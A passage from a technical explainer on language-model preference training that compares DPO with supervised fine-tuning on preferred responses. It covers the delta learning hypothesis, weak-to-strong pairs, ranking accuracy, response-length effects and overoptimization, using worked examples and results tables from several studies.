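Still, uneven tuning is unlikely to explain the overall pattern. RWR was tuned over as many combinations of settings as DPO and did worse in both length tasks where the methods differed. In the bandit problem, all methods had the same learning rates. Rafailov and colleagues barely tuned DPO for summarisation, and it still did much better than the SFT model. In the full-scale experiments, the size of DPO's lead is less certain than the fact that it leads.

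### When good responses are unlikely

Tajwar and colleagues conclude from these experiments that a negative gradient helps when the responses with the highest reward are unlikely under the reference model. When the reference model already gives those responses high probability, supervised training on good responses can do just as well.

A simple reason for this is that Pref-FT can at best match the distribution of preferred responses. Suppose the best response to a prompt has a probability of 30% under the reference model. Perfect Pref-FT would raise it to 51%, the chance that at least one of two samples is that response. If its probability is one in a million, perfect Pref-FT could raise it to two in a million, and the model would still almost never produce it. DPO's contrastive loss can do better if the pairs reveal what distinguishes good responses, because it can make those features more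 common in the model's responses than they are in the data.

The bandit problem shows how large this difference can be. When the training set contains the best of ten answers, a perfect imitator can make an answer at most ten times as likely. A rough calculation from the published formulas gives this imitator an average reward of 0.1 to 0.2 under R₁ and 0.4 to 0.6 under R₂. The maximum is 1 in both cases, so another method could gain more under R₁. Offline IPO reached 0.82 under R₁, far above the typical score of its training answers.

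The ceiling also applies only to one round of selection. If the model draws new answers after some training and imitates the best of them, each round can raise the probability of a good answer again. Tajwar and colleagues tested this with a version of RWR that sampled from the current model. It had no negative gradient, but it reached 0.88 in the bandit problem under R₁, slightly more than offline IPO. Fresh samples can therefore make up for the lack of contrast in a small problem.

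Fresh samples were less effective in the Min Length task. RWR with fresh samples reduced the average length to 65.5, with large variation between runs, and took 15.5 hours to converge. Offline DPO reached 1.0 and converged in 1.3 hours. IPO and DPO with fresh samples did at least as well as their offline versions in every task with published numbers, so fresh samples and these methods can work together.

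Tajwar and colleagues also offer a theoretical account, based on the two directions of KL divergence. Let p be the model's distribution over responses and q the ideal one. The forward divergence, KL(q‖p), is large if the model gives too little probability to responses that are common under q. Minimising it pushes the model to cover all of those responses, which they call "mode-covering" behaviour. The reverse divergence, KL(p‖q), is large if the model often produces responses that are rare under q. The model can keep it fairly low by concentrating on a few good responses, which they call "mode-seeking" behaviour.

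They prove that offline supervised methods, Pref-FT included, minimise a forward divergence. DPO doesn't minimise the reverse divergence, but they argue that it behaves in a similar way, because the probability it takes from dispreferred responses goes mostly to those that are already likely. They then compare one step of gradient descent on each divergence, in a simplified model where every response has its own adjustable score. Up to a constant that is the same for all responses, the log-probability of a response changes by

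forward: η (q − p)

reverse: η p (log(q/p) + KL(p‖q))

Suppose two responses each have a probability of 40%, and their ideal probabilities are 30% and 10%. With η = 1, the forward step widens the gap between their log-probabilities by 0.2 nats, and the reverse step widens it by 0.44 nats, more than twice as much. This fits the idea that contrastive training moves probability more aggressively.

However, the reverse step is multiplied by p, so it has little effect on responses that are currently rare. Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, and the good one has a probability of 1% but should have 50%. The forward step raises its log-probability relative to the other response by 0.98 nats, and the reverse step by only 0.09. The reverse divergence is therefore slower exactly where, according to the rule, a negative gradient should help most. Similarly, the claim that Tajwar and colleagues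 prove about two equally likely responses holds only if their current probability exceeds a value between the two ideal probabilities.

The theory explains how a model can quickly choose between responses that are already likely. It doesn't explain why contrast helps with unlikely ones, and the evidence for the rule is mainly experimental. The limit on what imitation can achieve seems a better explanation. Pref-FT learns to match the distribution of preferred responses, which may be far from the ideal one, so matching it faster wouldn't help.

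Applying the rule to a real dataset requires knowing where the best responses lie, which nobody can observe directly. Tajwar and colleagues argue that real preference tasks usually resemble Min Length, where unlikely responses earn the highest rewards. They cite as evidence that judges tend to prefer much longer responses. If so, part of DPO's advantage on AlpacaFarm and UltraFeedback may come from producing longer responses than Pref-FT does. Comparing the two methods' responses at matched lengths would show how much of the advantage remains.

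## How does the comparison depend on the quality of the preferred responses?

Pref-FT makes a model's writing more like the preferred responses, so it helps when those responses are better than the model's own and usually hurts when they are worse. DPO learns from the difference between the two responses in a pair, so it can improve a model even when the preferred responses are worse than what the model already writes, provided the dispreferred ones are worse still in ways that matter. When the preferred responses come from a much stronger model, Pref-FT provides most of the benefit, and DPO's advantage is smaller and less certain.

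### What the two losses predict

Perfect Pref-FT reproduces the distribution of the preferred responses. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, worked out the equivalent result for DPO. Suppose the preferred responses to a prompt come from one distribution, π_w, and the dispreferred ones come independently from another, π_l. The model that minimises the DPO loss is then

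π_DPO(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · (π_w(y|x) / π_l(y|x))^(1/β)

When a pair contains one response from the preferred source π_w and one from the dispreferred source π_l, the odds that response a is the preferred one rather than response b are π_w(a)·π_l(b) to π_w(b)·π_l(a). The DPO loss is lowest when the implicit rewards reproduce these odds, which happens when β log(π/π_ref) equals log(π_w/π_l) plus a constant. DPO's ideal solution therefore depends on how much more likely the preferred source is than the dispreferred source to write a given response, so the preferred source can be weak in absolute terms.

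Suppose every response is poor, fair or good, and the reference model writes these 20%, 40% and 40% of the time. The table gives the share of good responses after ideal training on four invented datasets, with β = 1. Each source's shares are listed in the order poor, fair, good.

| Preferred responses compared with the model's own | Preferred source | Dispreferred source | Good responses, Pref-FT | Good responses, DPO |
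|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worse | 40 / 40 / 20 | 75 / 20 / 5 | 20% | 64% |
| Equal | 20 / 40 / 40 | 75 / 20 / 5 | 40% | 79% |
| Better, weak alternative | 5 / 25 / 70 | 75 / 20 / 5 | 70% | 92% |
| Better, strong alternative | 5 / 25 / 70 | 10 / 25 / 65 | 70% | 46% |

In the first row, the preferred source writes good responses half as often as the reference model but four times as often as the dispreferred source. Pref-FT copies the preferred source's 20% rate of good responses, while DPO multiplies the reference model's probability of a good response by four before rescaling. In the last row, both sources write good responses at similarly high rates, so their ratio gives little information about quality and Pref-FT does better. A smaller β amplifies the differences between sources, and at β = 0.1 DPO's figure in the last row rises to 68%.

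These predictions assume that training reaches the ideal solution and that the two sources differ only in quality. The second assumption causes more problems in practice.

### Preferred responses worse than the model's own

Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) tested the first case in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*. They removed from UltraFeedback every response by a model whose rating on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on models' answers, was near or above that of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small Meta model from 2024. They then trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and a larger Llama model on the remaining pairs, once with Pref-FT and once with DPO. The table shows average scores on eight benchmarks covering knowledge, reasoning, mathematics, coding, truthfulness and instruction following.

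| Model | Before | Pref-FT | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 57.8 | 54.0 | 59.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 63.9 | 56.1 | 64.5 |

Most of the difference between the methods arises because Pref-FT made the models worse. DPO improved them by only 1.2 and 0.6 points. Pref-FT also hurt the larger model more, as one would expect if both models moved towards the same weak responses.

Geng and colleagues call their explanation the delta learning hypothesis, where "delta" is the difference in quality between the two responses in a pair. They also tested it on a countable feature, the number of bold headings in a response. Before training, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct averaged 5.9 bold headings per response.

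| Method | Headings in preferred response | Headings in dispreferred response | Headings written after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pref-FT | 9 | not used | 24.6 |
| Pref-FT | 3 | not used | 4.4 |
| Pref-FT | 2 | not used | 2.9 |
| DPO | 3 | 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO | 2 | 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO | 3 | 3 | 6.1 |

Pref-FT moved the model towards the number of headings in its training data, although it overshot when that number was nine, which perfect imitation can't explain. DPO taught the model to use more headings, even though both responses in each training pair had fewer than the model's usual number. The last two rows rule out a general effect of DPO training, because the increase disappeared when the paired responses had the same number of headings and became a decrease when the response with fewer headings was preferred.

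The figure of 81.1 is also a sign that the training went too far. The model had begun to turn almost every word into a heading, because the pairs taught it to use more headings but not when to stop. DPO similarly reduced responses to a single token in the Min Length task.

### Why two weak sources can teach a stronger model

To explain how this can work, Geng and colleagues analysed a much simpler learner, a logistic regression that answers yes or no. Its input is a list of numbers x, its parameters are θ, and it says yes with probability σ(θ · x). The gradient of the log-likelihood of a label y (1 for yes, 0 for no) is

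(y − σ(θ · x)) · x

Two teachers label each input, and the student learns to prefer the better teacher's label y_w to the worse teacher's label y_l. Subtracting the two gradients cancels the student's own prediction and leaves (y_w − y_l) · x, which is zero when the teachers agree. If the inputs follow a standard normal distribution, the average update points along the difference between the two teachers' parameter vectors, each scaled to length 1. This difference always has a positive component in the true direction, however bad both teachers are, because the better teacher is closer to the truth.

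For example, let the true direction be (1, 0, 0). A model's accuracy depends only on the angle between its parameters and the truth.

| Model | Parameters | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Student | (0.8, 0.6, 0) | 79.5% |
| Better teacher | (0.6, 0, 0.8) | 70.5% |
| Worse teacher | (0.28, 0, 0.96) | 59.0% |
| Student plus the teachers' difference | (1.12, 0.6, −0.16) | 83.9% |

A student that imitated the better teacher perfectly would fall to 70.5%. Learning from the difference between the two teachers raises the student to 83.9%, which is above both teachers and its own starting point.

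The example is favourable because the teachers make the same kind of error, in the third coordinate, and most of it cancels. If the worse teacher's error were in a fourth coordinate instead, the same full step would lower the student's accuracy to 71.6%, although a step a tenth as long would still raise it slightly, to 79.8%. Training can therefore go on too long. The theorem also requires that the teachers' errors don't reinforce the student's. Geng and colleagues prove that this holds for most pairs of teachers when there are many parameters, because random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular. Real language models learn from overlapping data, so their errors may be less independent than the proof assumes.

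### Later tests with weak responses

Two papers from 2026 repeated the comparison on harder tasks. In *Decomposing the Delta*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained Nemotron-8B, a reasoning model, on 16,500 mathematics problems. They built a weak dataset by labelling solutions from s1-7B as preferred to solutions from the smaller s1-3B, without checking any answers. For a strong dataset, they used solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a far more capable model, and labelled correct ones as preferred to incorrect ones. One pass of SFT on the s1-7B solutions made the model worse, while one pass on DeepSeek-R1's solutions made it better. DPO improved the model by similar amounts with either dataset.

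Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models*, tried to improve Qwen3-8B with responses from models that all scored below it. Their tasks included agentic search, in which a model alternates between reasoning and looking things up. SFT on the preferred responses from Qwen3-4B again made Qwen3-8B worse. Training on pairs of responses from the best single source improved it by about 3 points on average, and merging what it had learned from four sources improved it by 7.3 points.

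Plain DPO caused a different problem in the search task, where it reduced the share of correctly formatted responses from 97% to 83%. Sun and colleagues switched to ORPO, Hong and colleagues' combination of SFT and a contrastive penalty, which brought the share back to 97%. Although imitating the weak preferred responses was harmful by itself, it helped when combined with the contrastive penalty because those responses were reliably formatted.

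Contrast can also enter before training, when a weak model writes the responses. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2026) uses a 3B model to train a 7B one, both from the Qwen2.5 family. The 3B model exists in two versions, before and after DPO. When writing a response, the method scores each candidate token by

(1 − α) log(π_after / π_before) + α log π_after

where α is between 0 and 1, and a smaller α gives more weight to what DPO changed. Suppose DPO raised one token's probability from 10% to 30% and left another's at 40%. With α = 0.5, the first token scores −0.05 and the second −0.46, so the method favours the first even though the trained model finds it less likely.

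The table shows what happened to the 7B model's average score on two instruction-following benchmarks, AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard.

| Training of the 7B model | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 35.2 |
| SFT on responses from the 3B model before DPO | 23.4 |
| SFT on responses from the 3B model after DPO | 35.9 |
| SFT on responses written with the contrastive score | 48.0 |
| The same, followed by DPO | 52.7 |

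The 3B model scored 22.8 before DPO and 37.8 after, so SFT brought the 7B model close to its teacher's level in both cases. SFT worked well on the responses that the contrastive score produced, so Pref-FT's weakness in the earlier experiments came from the responses it imitated. A further round of DPO, with the teacher's responses as preferred and the 7B model's own as rejected, still added 4.7 points.

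### Preferred responses as good as the model's own

Pref-FT gives a model nothing new to learn if the preferred responses are ordinary samples from that model. Geng and colleagues tested this case by having Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answer 50,000 prompts and pairing its answers with those of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Training the 8B model on its own answers lowered its average score from 63.9 to 62.7, possibly because it overfitted to them. DPO raised the score to 64.3 when the 8B model's answers were preferred and lowered it to 63.2 when the 3B model's were. The gain is small, but the drop when the preferences were reversed makes it more credible.

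Pref-FT can help more when a judge picks the better of two samples, as in AlpacaFarm. It matched DPO in the Mode Length task, where the model already tended to produce the best responses.

Geng and colleagues then tried the idea on a complete recipe for Tülu 3, an openly documented model from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). The original recipe collects responses to 271,000 prompts, many from models with 70 billion parameters or more, and uses GPT-4o to choose between them, at a cost of about $10,000. They kept the prompts and the 8-billion-parameter starting model but took every preferred response from one small model and every dispreferred response from an even smaller one. The scores are averages over 11 benchmarks.

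| Preference pairs | Score of the model that wrote the preferred responses | Tülu after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| None | not applicable | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Original Tülu 3 pairs | several stronger models | 63.0 |

Despite their lower averages, the small models outperformed Tülu on some tasks. Qwen 2.5 3B scored 63.1 on MATH, twice Tülu's 31.2, so some of Tülu's improvement there may have come from training on solutions better than its own. The 1.5B model's GSM8K result is cleaner evidence, because that model scored 66.2, well below Tülu's 76.0, and DPO on its responses still raised Tülu to 79.8.

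Ai2 later used the same idea to train Olmo 3, its next family of open models. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that some completions were no longer useful for SFT, so the developers paired them with even worse ones and trained with DPO. The report describes this stage as adding capabilities beyond what SFT alone can provide.

*Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a second model trained on this data, whose pairs contrast reasoning by Qwen3-32B with reasoning by the far weaker Qwen3-0.6B. Instella-MoE is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its subnetworks. At first, DPO made the model less accurate than it had been after SFT. Its developers had not seen this drop with an ordinary model, and DPO worked once they switched off the mechanisms that spread tokens evenly across the subnetworks. DPO can therefore fail even when the pairs differ clearly in quality,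 because of training details unrelated to the data.

### Preferred responses better than the model's own

Pref-FT is well suited to strong preferred responses. Geng and colleagues trained the same Tülu model with SFT on responses from each of six Qwen 2.5 models, ranging from 1.5B to 72B parameters. Tülu improved only when the source model was stronger than it was, and stronger sources produced larger gains.

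DPO with preferred responses from the 3B model still improved Tülu more than SFT did with responses from the 72B model. Two things favoured DPO in this comparison. Tülu had already been through SFT on strong demonstrations, which may have left little for more SFT to add. Geng and colleagues also reported the best DPO result across the available dispreferred sources for each source of preferred responses, while SFT had only one dataset per source.

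Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, found results more favourable to SFT. They trained pre-trained models from 2023 and early 2024, including Llama, Mistral and Yi, on prompts from ShareGPT, a collection of ChatGPT conversations. The usual pipeline was SFT on GPT-3.5's responses to 10% of the prompts, then DPO on the rest, with GPT-4 choosing between a GPT-3.5 response and the model's own. For most models, this beat SFT on GPT-3.5's responses alone by a wide margin, often more than 10 points of win rate. But SFT on GPT-4's responses to all the prompts did as well as this pipeline or better for every model tested. The results were similar when Claude replaced GPT-4.

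This comparison changes the responses as well as the method, so it doesn't isolate the effect of contrasting preferred with rejected responses. SFT trained on responses written by GPT-4, while DPO trained on GPT-4's preferences between weaker responses. Sharma and colleagues illustrate the difference with a simulated choice among 100 actions, in which the teacher's actions rank around the 80th percentile and the student's around the 40th. Imitating the teacher led to higher reward than learning from the teacher's preferences between the student's actions, because those pairs rarely contained a very good action.

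A second experiment is closer to a comparison of Pref-FT and DPO. Sharma and colleagues used GPT-4's responses in both stages, so DPO contrasted GPT-4's responses with the model's own. DPO gave little or no improvement over SFT on GPT-4's responses alone. The simulation can't explain this result, because these pairs did contain very good responses.

Pan and colleagues offer an explanation based on DPO in which strong, fixed responses are preferred to fresh samples from the model being trained. When β is small, all pairs keep roughly equal weight, so the average step follows ḡ_w − ḡ_l, as it does at the start of any DPO run. Because the rejected responses are fresh samples from the model, ḡ_l is zero, and the step follows ḡ_w, as in Pref-FT. A smaller second term penalises moving away from the reference model. Sharma and colleagues sampled from the model only once, before DPO, so the argument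 applies to the start of their runs and becomes less exact as the model changes.

Pan and colleagues tested the prediction on the same Tülu model that Geng and colleagues used. They gathered five responses to each of about 42,000 UltraFeedback prompts, ranked them with a reward model, and used the best as the preferred response. The table combines results from two of their experiments. AlpacaEval 2 scores are adjusted for response length. MMLU tests knowledge, IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions in ways a program can check, and TruthfulQA uses questions that invite common misconceptions.

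| Training | AlpacaEval 2 | MMLU | IFEval | TruthfulQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.7 | 62.1 | 74.3 | 46.8 | 76.8 |
| Pref-FT | 35.8 | 61.6 | 74.1 | 57.1 | 79.5 |
| DPO against fresh samples | 37.6 | 62.0 | 74.5 | 58.0 | 79.7 |
| DPO against the worst of the five | 36.5 | 64.8 | 77.4 | 62.2 | 80.4 |

As predicted, DPO against fresh samples scored within 2 points of Pref-FT on every benchmark. Pan and colleagues take this as evidence that DPO learns mainly from the preferred responses. The result in the last row qualifies that conclusion, because ordinary DPO beat Pref-FT on all five benchmarks, by 0.7 to 5.1 points, when it paired the same preferred responses with poor stored ones. Pref-FT matched nearly all of DPO's gain on AlpacaEval 2 but lost a little on MMLU and IFEval, where DPO improved. With preferred responses this good, contrast mattered less than in the earlier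 experiments but still helped.

### Do Pan and Geng disagree?

Pan and colleagues conclude that the quality of the preferred response matters most for DPO. Geng and colleagues instead emphasise the difference between the preferred and rejected responses, although the two groups' data conflict less than these summaries do.

Two studies found that making the dispreferred response worse stops helping fairly soon. Geng and colleagues trained Tülu on responses from all 21 pairings of seven Qwen 2.5 models and had GPT-4o rate the responses from 1 to 5. Performance rose with the average difference in rating up to about 0.55 and then levelled off. Pan and colleagues kept the preferred responses fixed and varied how much worse the dispreferred ones were, which changed the AlpacaEval 2 score by only 0.8 to 1.4 points. Their smallest average difference may already have been large enough to give most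 of the benefit.

Both studies also found that DPO works with mediocre preferred responses. When Pan and colleagues trained Tülu to prefer the second-worst of the five UltraFeedback responses to the worst, its AlpacaEval 2 score rose from 12.7 to 25.8, and only its MMLU score fell. The same pairing on Open Assistant 2, a smaller dataset, only slightly improved scores on three of the five benchmarks and reduced the IFEval score from 74.3 to 66.5.

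The remaining disagreement is about whether improving preferred responses that are already good helps further. Pan and colleagues found that better preferred responses raised AlpacaEval 2 scores by 7.1 to 8.7 points when the difference in reward was held roughly constant. Geng and colleagues saw little further gain once the preferred responses came from a model as strong as Tülu. One possible reason is that Pan and colleagues' lower-quality responses were below Tülu's level. Geng and colleagues also found that quality matters below that level, since the 1.5B model's responses helped less than the size of the difference would predict. Another possible reason is that the studies used different measures. An 8-point gain on AlpacaEval 2 adds only 0.7 points to an average of 11 benchmarks, although Pan and colleagues' other scores also rose.

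Pan and colleagues' theory doesn't settle the question in favour of preferred quality either. They point out that DPO's ideal solution is π_w when β = 1 and the dispreferred responses come from the reference model, and they argue that DPO can't be expected to do much better than its preferred responses. But the formula for the ideal solution doesn't limit DPO to the level of the preferred source, because it raises π_w/π_l to the power 1/β. At β = 0.1, a response that the preferred source writes twice as often as the dispreferred one becomes about a thousand times more likely relative to a response that both write equally often.

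### When the difference teaches the wrong thing

DPO can make a model worse even when the preferred responses are better than the rejected ones. This happened to Tülu in two of Geng and colleagues' 21 pairings, where responses from Qwen 2.5 72B were preferred over those from the 32B and 14B models. Both the preferred and rejected responses became less likely during training, which is the likelihood displacement described earlier. Since both were much better than what Tülu would have written, the model may have been unlearning good behaviour. Pref-FT would be the safer choice here, as SFT on the 72B model's responses did improve Tülu.

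Differences in style can also drown out differences in quality. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, point out that when one model writes every preferred response and another writes every dispreferred one, any habit that separates the two models also predicts the label. If a habit appears in a share p_w of the preferred responses and p_l of the dispreferred ones, someone who looked only at that habit could guess the label with accuracy

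½ + ½ |p_w − p_l|

If the larger model uses bullet points in 80% of its responses and the smaller one in 30%, you can pick the preferred response 75% of the time by looking only at bullet points. More data doesn't help, because the added pairs have the same difference in bullet point use.

Curci and colleagues measured how strong these clues were. Qwen3-4B's response was longer than Qwen3-0.6B's in 82% of pairs. In a dataset where a judge had chosen between responses from many models, the chosen response was longer in 55% of pairs. For one pair of models, a simple classifier that saw only formatting could perfectly tell which model wrote each response to GSM8K problems.

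DPO on the judged dataset raised the average score of OLMo2-1B-SFT by 4.8 points. When the responses to the same prompts came from a single pair of models instead, the score fell by 0.1 points on average across the pairs tried. Drawing the responses from nine models, still without a judge, gave better results than single pairs for three of four other models, but these results were still well below those from the judged dataset.

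Geng and colleagues had found that a single pair could match the judged data on OLMo-2-7B-SFT, a larger related model. They used the Qwen 2.5 pair that had worked best on Tülu. Curci and colleagues did not test that pair, so the choice of pair and the size of the student could both explain the different outcomes. Their results show that weak pairs can fail under DPO, but they did not test Pref-FT, so we don't know whether imitating the same responses would have been better or worse.

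Lee and colleagues found that preference labels can help even when they favour incorrect solutions. They paired solutions from Nemotron-4B by whether the final answer was correct and trained Nemotron-8B on each of the four combinations. Its mathematics score rose from about 71.1% to 73.0% when correct solutions were preferred to incorrect ones, but it also rose when the preference was reversed. The scores for the four combinations differed by at most 1.1 points. Lee and colleagues think that the quality of the reasoning matters more than the final answer. Alternatively, part of the gain may not depend on which response the label favours. A run with the labels reversed, like those of Geng and colleagues, is a useful check for this.

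### Choosing a method for a given dataset

The source of the preferred responses gives a first indication of their quality. Responses from a much stronger model are a good target for Pref-FT, especially if the model being trained has had little SFT, while those from a clearly weaker model are a poor one. Human authorship is a less reliable guide to quality. Sharma and colleagues suggest that people often prefer longer and more detailed answers than they would bother to write, so human demonstrations can be worse than the best responses a model already produces.

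A direct comparison is more reliable. A developer can take a few hundred prompts from the dataset, sample the model's own response to each, and have a judge compare it with the preferred one. With 400 prompts, the win rate has a standard error of about 2.5 percentage points. If the preferred responses win much less than half the time, Pref-FT will probably make the model worse and DPO is the better choice. If they win about half the time, Pref-FT offers little benefit, but DPO may help if the dispreferred responses are clearly worse. If they win most of the time, Pref-FT is a sensible first step, and DPO is worth trying afterwards to see whether it helps further. There is no established cut-off. The comparison should cover each important task separately, since the model that wrote the preferred responses may be weaker on average but still give better answers in mathematics.

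Before using DPO, the developer should also compare the two responses within each pair. If length or formatting alone predicts well which one is preferred, DPO is likely to teach the model to produce that length or formatting. Mixing responses from more models or having a judge label the pairs should make these features less predictive.

DPO works worst when both responses in each pair are much better than the model's own and differ little from each other. Pref-FT can use such data unchanged. To use DPO, the developer could replace the dispreferred responses with ones from a weaker model, which creates a clear difference and avoids training the model away from good answers.

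## Does a wider gap mean a better model?

Early in DPO training, the model's responses usually improve as the gap widens. Later, the gap often keeps widening while the responses get worse. This can happen because researchers measure the gap on responses in a dataset but judge quality on responses the trained model writes.

### Four measures

| Measure | Definition | Measured on |
|---|---|---|
| Gap | How much more likely the preferred response is than the dispreferred one, in nats | Stored pairs |
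| DPO margin | β × (current gap − reference gap) | Stored pairs |
| Ranking accuracy | Share of pairs with a positive gap | Stored pairs |
| Win rate | Share of prompts on which a judge prefers the model's response to a comparison response | New responses |

Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, used ranking accuracy to check whether preference training makes preferred responses more likely than rejected ones. They distinguish it from reward accuracy, the share of pairs with a positive DPO margin. The pair in the first section's worked example, whose gap moved from −5 to −1, is correct by reward accuracy but wrong by ranking accuracy. Chen and colleagues consider ranking accuracy more relevant in practice, because users sample from the model itself, not from its ratio to the reference model. However, a model could classify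 stored pairs very well and still write badly, and they don't recommend ranking accuracy as a measure of quality.

### The loss can fall while the order stays wrong

Suppose β = 0.1 and the reference gap is −20 nats. The DPO loss starts at 0.69. Lowering it to 0.30 takes a margin of 1.05, so the gap has to widen by about 10.5 nats, which brings it to −9.5. The loss has more than halved, but the dispreferred response is still about 13,000 times as likely as the preferred one.

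Chen and colleagues prove that a pair is in the correct order exactly when its loss is at most −log σ(βc), where c is the reference model's log-probability for the dispreferred response minus that for the preferred one. The table gives this threshold for β = 0.1, along with the pair's weight in the DPO gradient when the order changes. The weight is 0.5 at the start of training.

| Reference gap | Loss at which the order changes | Weight at that point |
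|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.474 | 0.38 |
| −20 | 0.127 | 0.12 |
| −50 | 0.0067 | 0.0067 |

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, call the region between the reference gap and zero an "undesirable solution space" and argue that the shrinking weight can trap a model there. This seems too strong for moderate reference gaps, since a pair that starts at −20 still has about a quarter of its initial weight when the order changes. The argument is more convincing for a pair that starts at −50.

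Even ideal training can leave the order wrong. If a share α of judges prefer y_w, the ideal gap is

reference gap + (1/β) log(α / (1 − α))

With α = 80% and β = 0.1, the second term is 13.9 nats, as in the earlier two-answer example, so a reference gap of −20 ends at −6.1. Yang and colleagues conclude that DPO and RLHF pursue different objectives in such cases. But Chen and colleagues derive this formula for both methods without any condition on the reference gap, so with accurate preference data both should end at the same negative value. This value results from the penalty for moving away from the reference model, and doesn't show that DPO failed to optimise its loss.

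### Ranking accuracy in practice

Chen and colleagues measured four released chat models on AlpacaFarm pairs with votes from several people. The models ranked only 40–42% of the pairs correctly. Ideal training would have given 93–99% (medians over several values of β). These ideal figures are probably too high, because the calculation assumes that after four unanimous votes there is only about a 0.1% chance that the other response is better. At β = 0.1, that assumption allows the gap to widen by 69 nats. If the real chance were 10%, the gap could widen by 22 nats.

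DPO hardly changed the ranking accuracy of these models. Zephyr-7B scored 41.5% before DPO and 42.1% after, and Tulu 2 7B scored 41.9% and 42.1%. These models may not have trained on similar pairs, so Chen and colleagues also ran DPO on Anthropic's dialogues and followed 1,000 of the training pairs. In Pythia-2.8B, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the wrongly ordered pairs by the time the validation loss was lowest, although the margins had risen steadily on most pairs. Pref-FT didn't raise ranking accuracy much either in the several models they tested. DPO widens the gap more than Pref-FT does, but here it rarely did so enough to reverse the reference model's ranking.

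DPO does much better on some datasets. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) compares Pref-FT with DPO on Ministral-8B, using the same legal data and training budget for both. The table shows how often each trained model gave the better response the higher summed log-likelihood.

| Test set | Before training | Pref-FT | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 373 examples | 56.8% | 60.3% | 72.7% |
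| 156 examples | 56.4% | 58.3% | 91.7% |

This may be because poor legal answers often have the same faults, such as claims without a source, so the pairs train the model in a consistent direction. This model is meant to judge other responses, so its developers want a positive gap. For a chatbot, the gap matters only if it affects what the model writes.

### How response length distorts the gap

Longer responses tend to have lower log-likelihoods, so length alone can make the gap negative. Suppose the preferred response has 300 tokens at an average of −0.9 nats, and the dispreferred one has 200 tokens at an average of −1.0. The totals are −270 and −200, so the gap is −70, even though the model predicts the preferred response better per token.

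Length therefore explains much of the poor ranking accuracy. When Chen and colleagues divided each log-likelihood by the number of tokens, accuracy on the AlpacaFarm pairs rose from 40–42% to 53–54%. On a test set of Reddit replies, the accuracy of the DPO version of Zephyr rose from 23.4% to 42.5%. However, as Chen and colleagues point out, there is no clear way to sample from a length-normalised likelihood, so we can't use the adjusted figure to determine which response the model is more likely to produce.

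The DPO margin removes the initial effect of length by subtracting the reference gap, but changes during training still depend on length. If a model has a 1% chance of stopping after each token, its responses average about 100 tokens. Halving that chance doubles the average length and makes each further token about 0.005 nats more likely. If the preferred response is 100 tokens longer than the dispreferred one, the gap between them widens by 0.5 nats. The model's responses are now twice as long but no better, although the gap has barely changed.

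Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, looked for this dependence in Pythia models trained on Reddit summaries. They fitted a straight line to predict the log-ratio of the trained to the reference model from response length. Length explained more of the log-ratio in the 1B model than in the 2.8B and 6.9B models, and more in runs that stayed close to the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues suggest that a model with limited room to change relies on simple features first.

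### Quality rises and then falls

Researchers had already seen this pattern in RLHF. A reward model only approximates what people want, so optimising a language model too far for the reward model's scores can make its responses worse. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, using a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judges.

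DPO has no separate reward model, but Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues found the same rise and fall. They trained models with DPO, IPO and SLiC, a contrastive method that uses a hinge loss, at seven values of β. They then used GPT-4 to compare the models' summaries with those in the dataset. For all three methods, the win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence from the reference model grew. In most runs with a weak penalty on KL divergence, the win rate peaked within the first quarter of one pass over the data. The 1B model deteriorated almost immediately, while the 6.9B model trained with IPO showed little or no decline.

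They fitted the win rates with a formula that Gao and colleagues had developed for RLHF:

R(d) = d (a − b log d), where d = √KL

The constants a and b depend on the setting. The curve peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1), and the gain falls to zero when the KL divergence reaches about 7.4 times its value at the peak. A quadratic curve in d fitted about as well, so the results support a rise and fall but don't establish this exact shape.

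The usual training statistics didn't reveal the decline. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues found little or no relationship between reward accuracy and win rate for DPO and SLiC. IPO showed a weak positive relationship, but only because larger models did better on both. Training loss didn't predict win rate any better than reward accuracy did.

Two other groups compared quality with the raw gap or its sign. Chen and colleagues followed Pythia-2.8B during DPO and had GPT-4 judge 500 of its responses. Ranking accuracy and win rate both rose at first, but then the win rate fell while ranking accuracy and test loss kept improving.

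They also changed the strength of the reference term, using the loss

−log σ( β (current gap − γ × reference gap) )

Ordinary DPO has γ = 1. At γ = 0 and β = 0.1, a pair with a reference gap of −20 starts with a weight of 0.88, so training concentrates on pairs in the wrong order. At γ = 2, the same pair starts with a weight of 0.12. Ranking accuracy and win rate moved together when γ was 1.25 or higher, the settings at which the reference model had the most influence.

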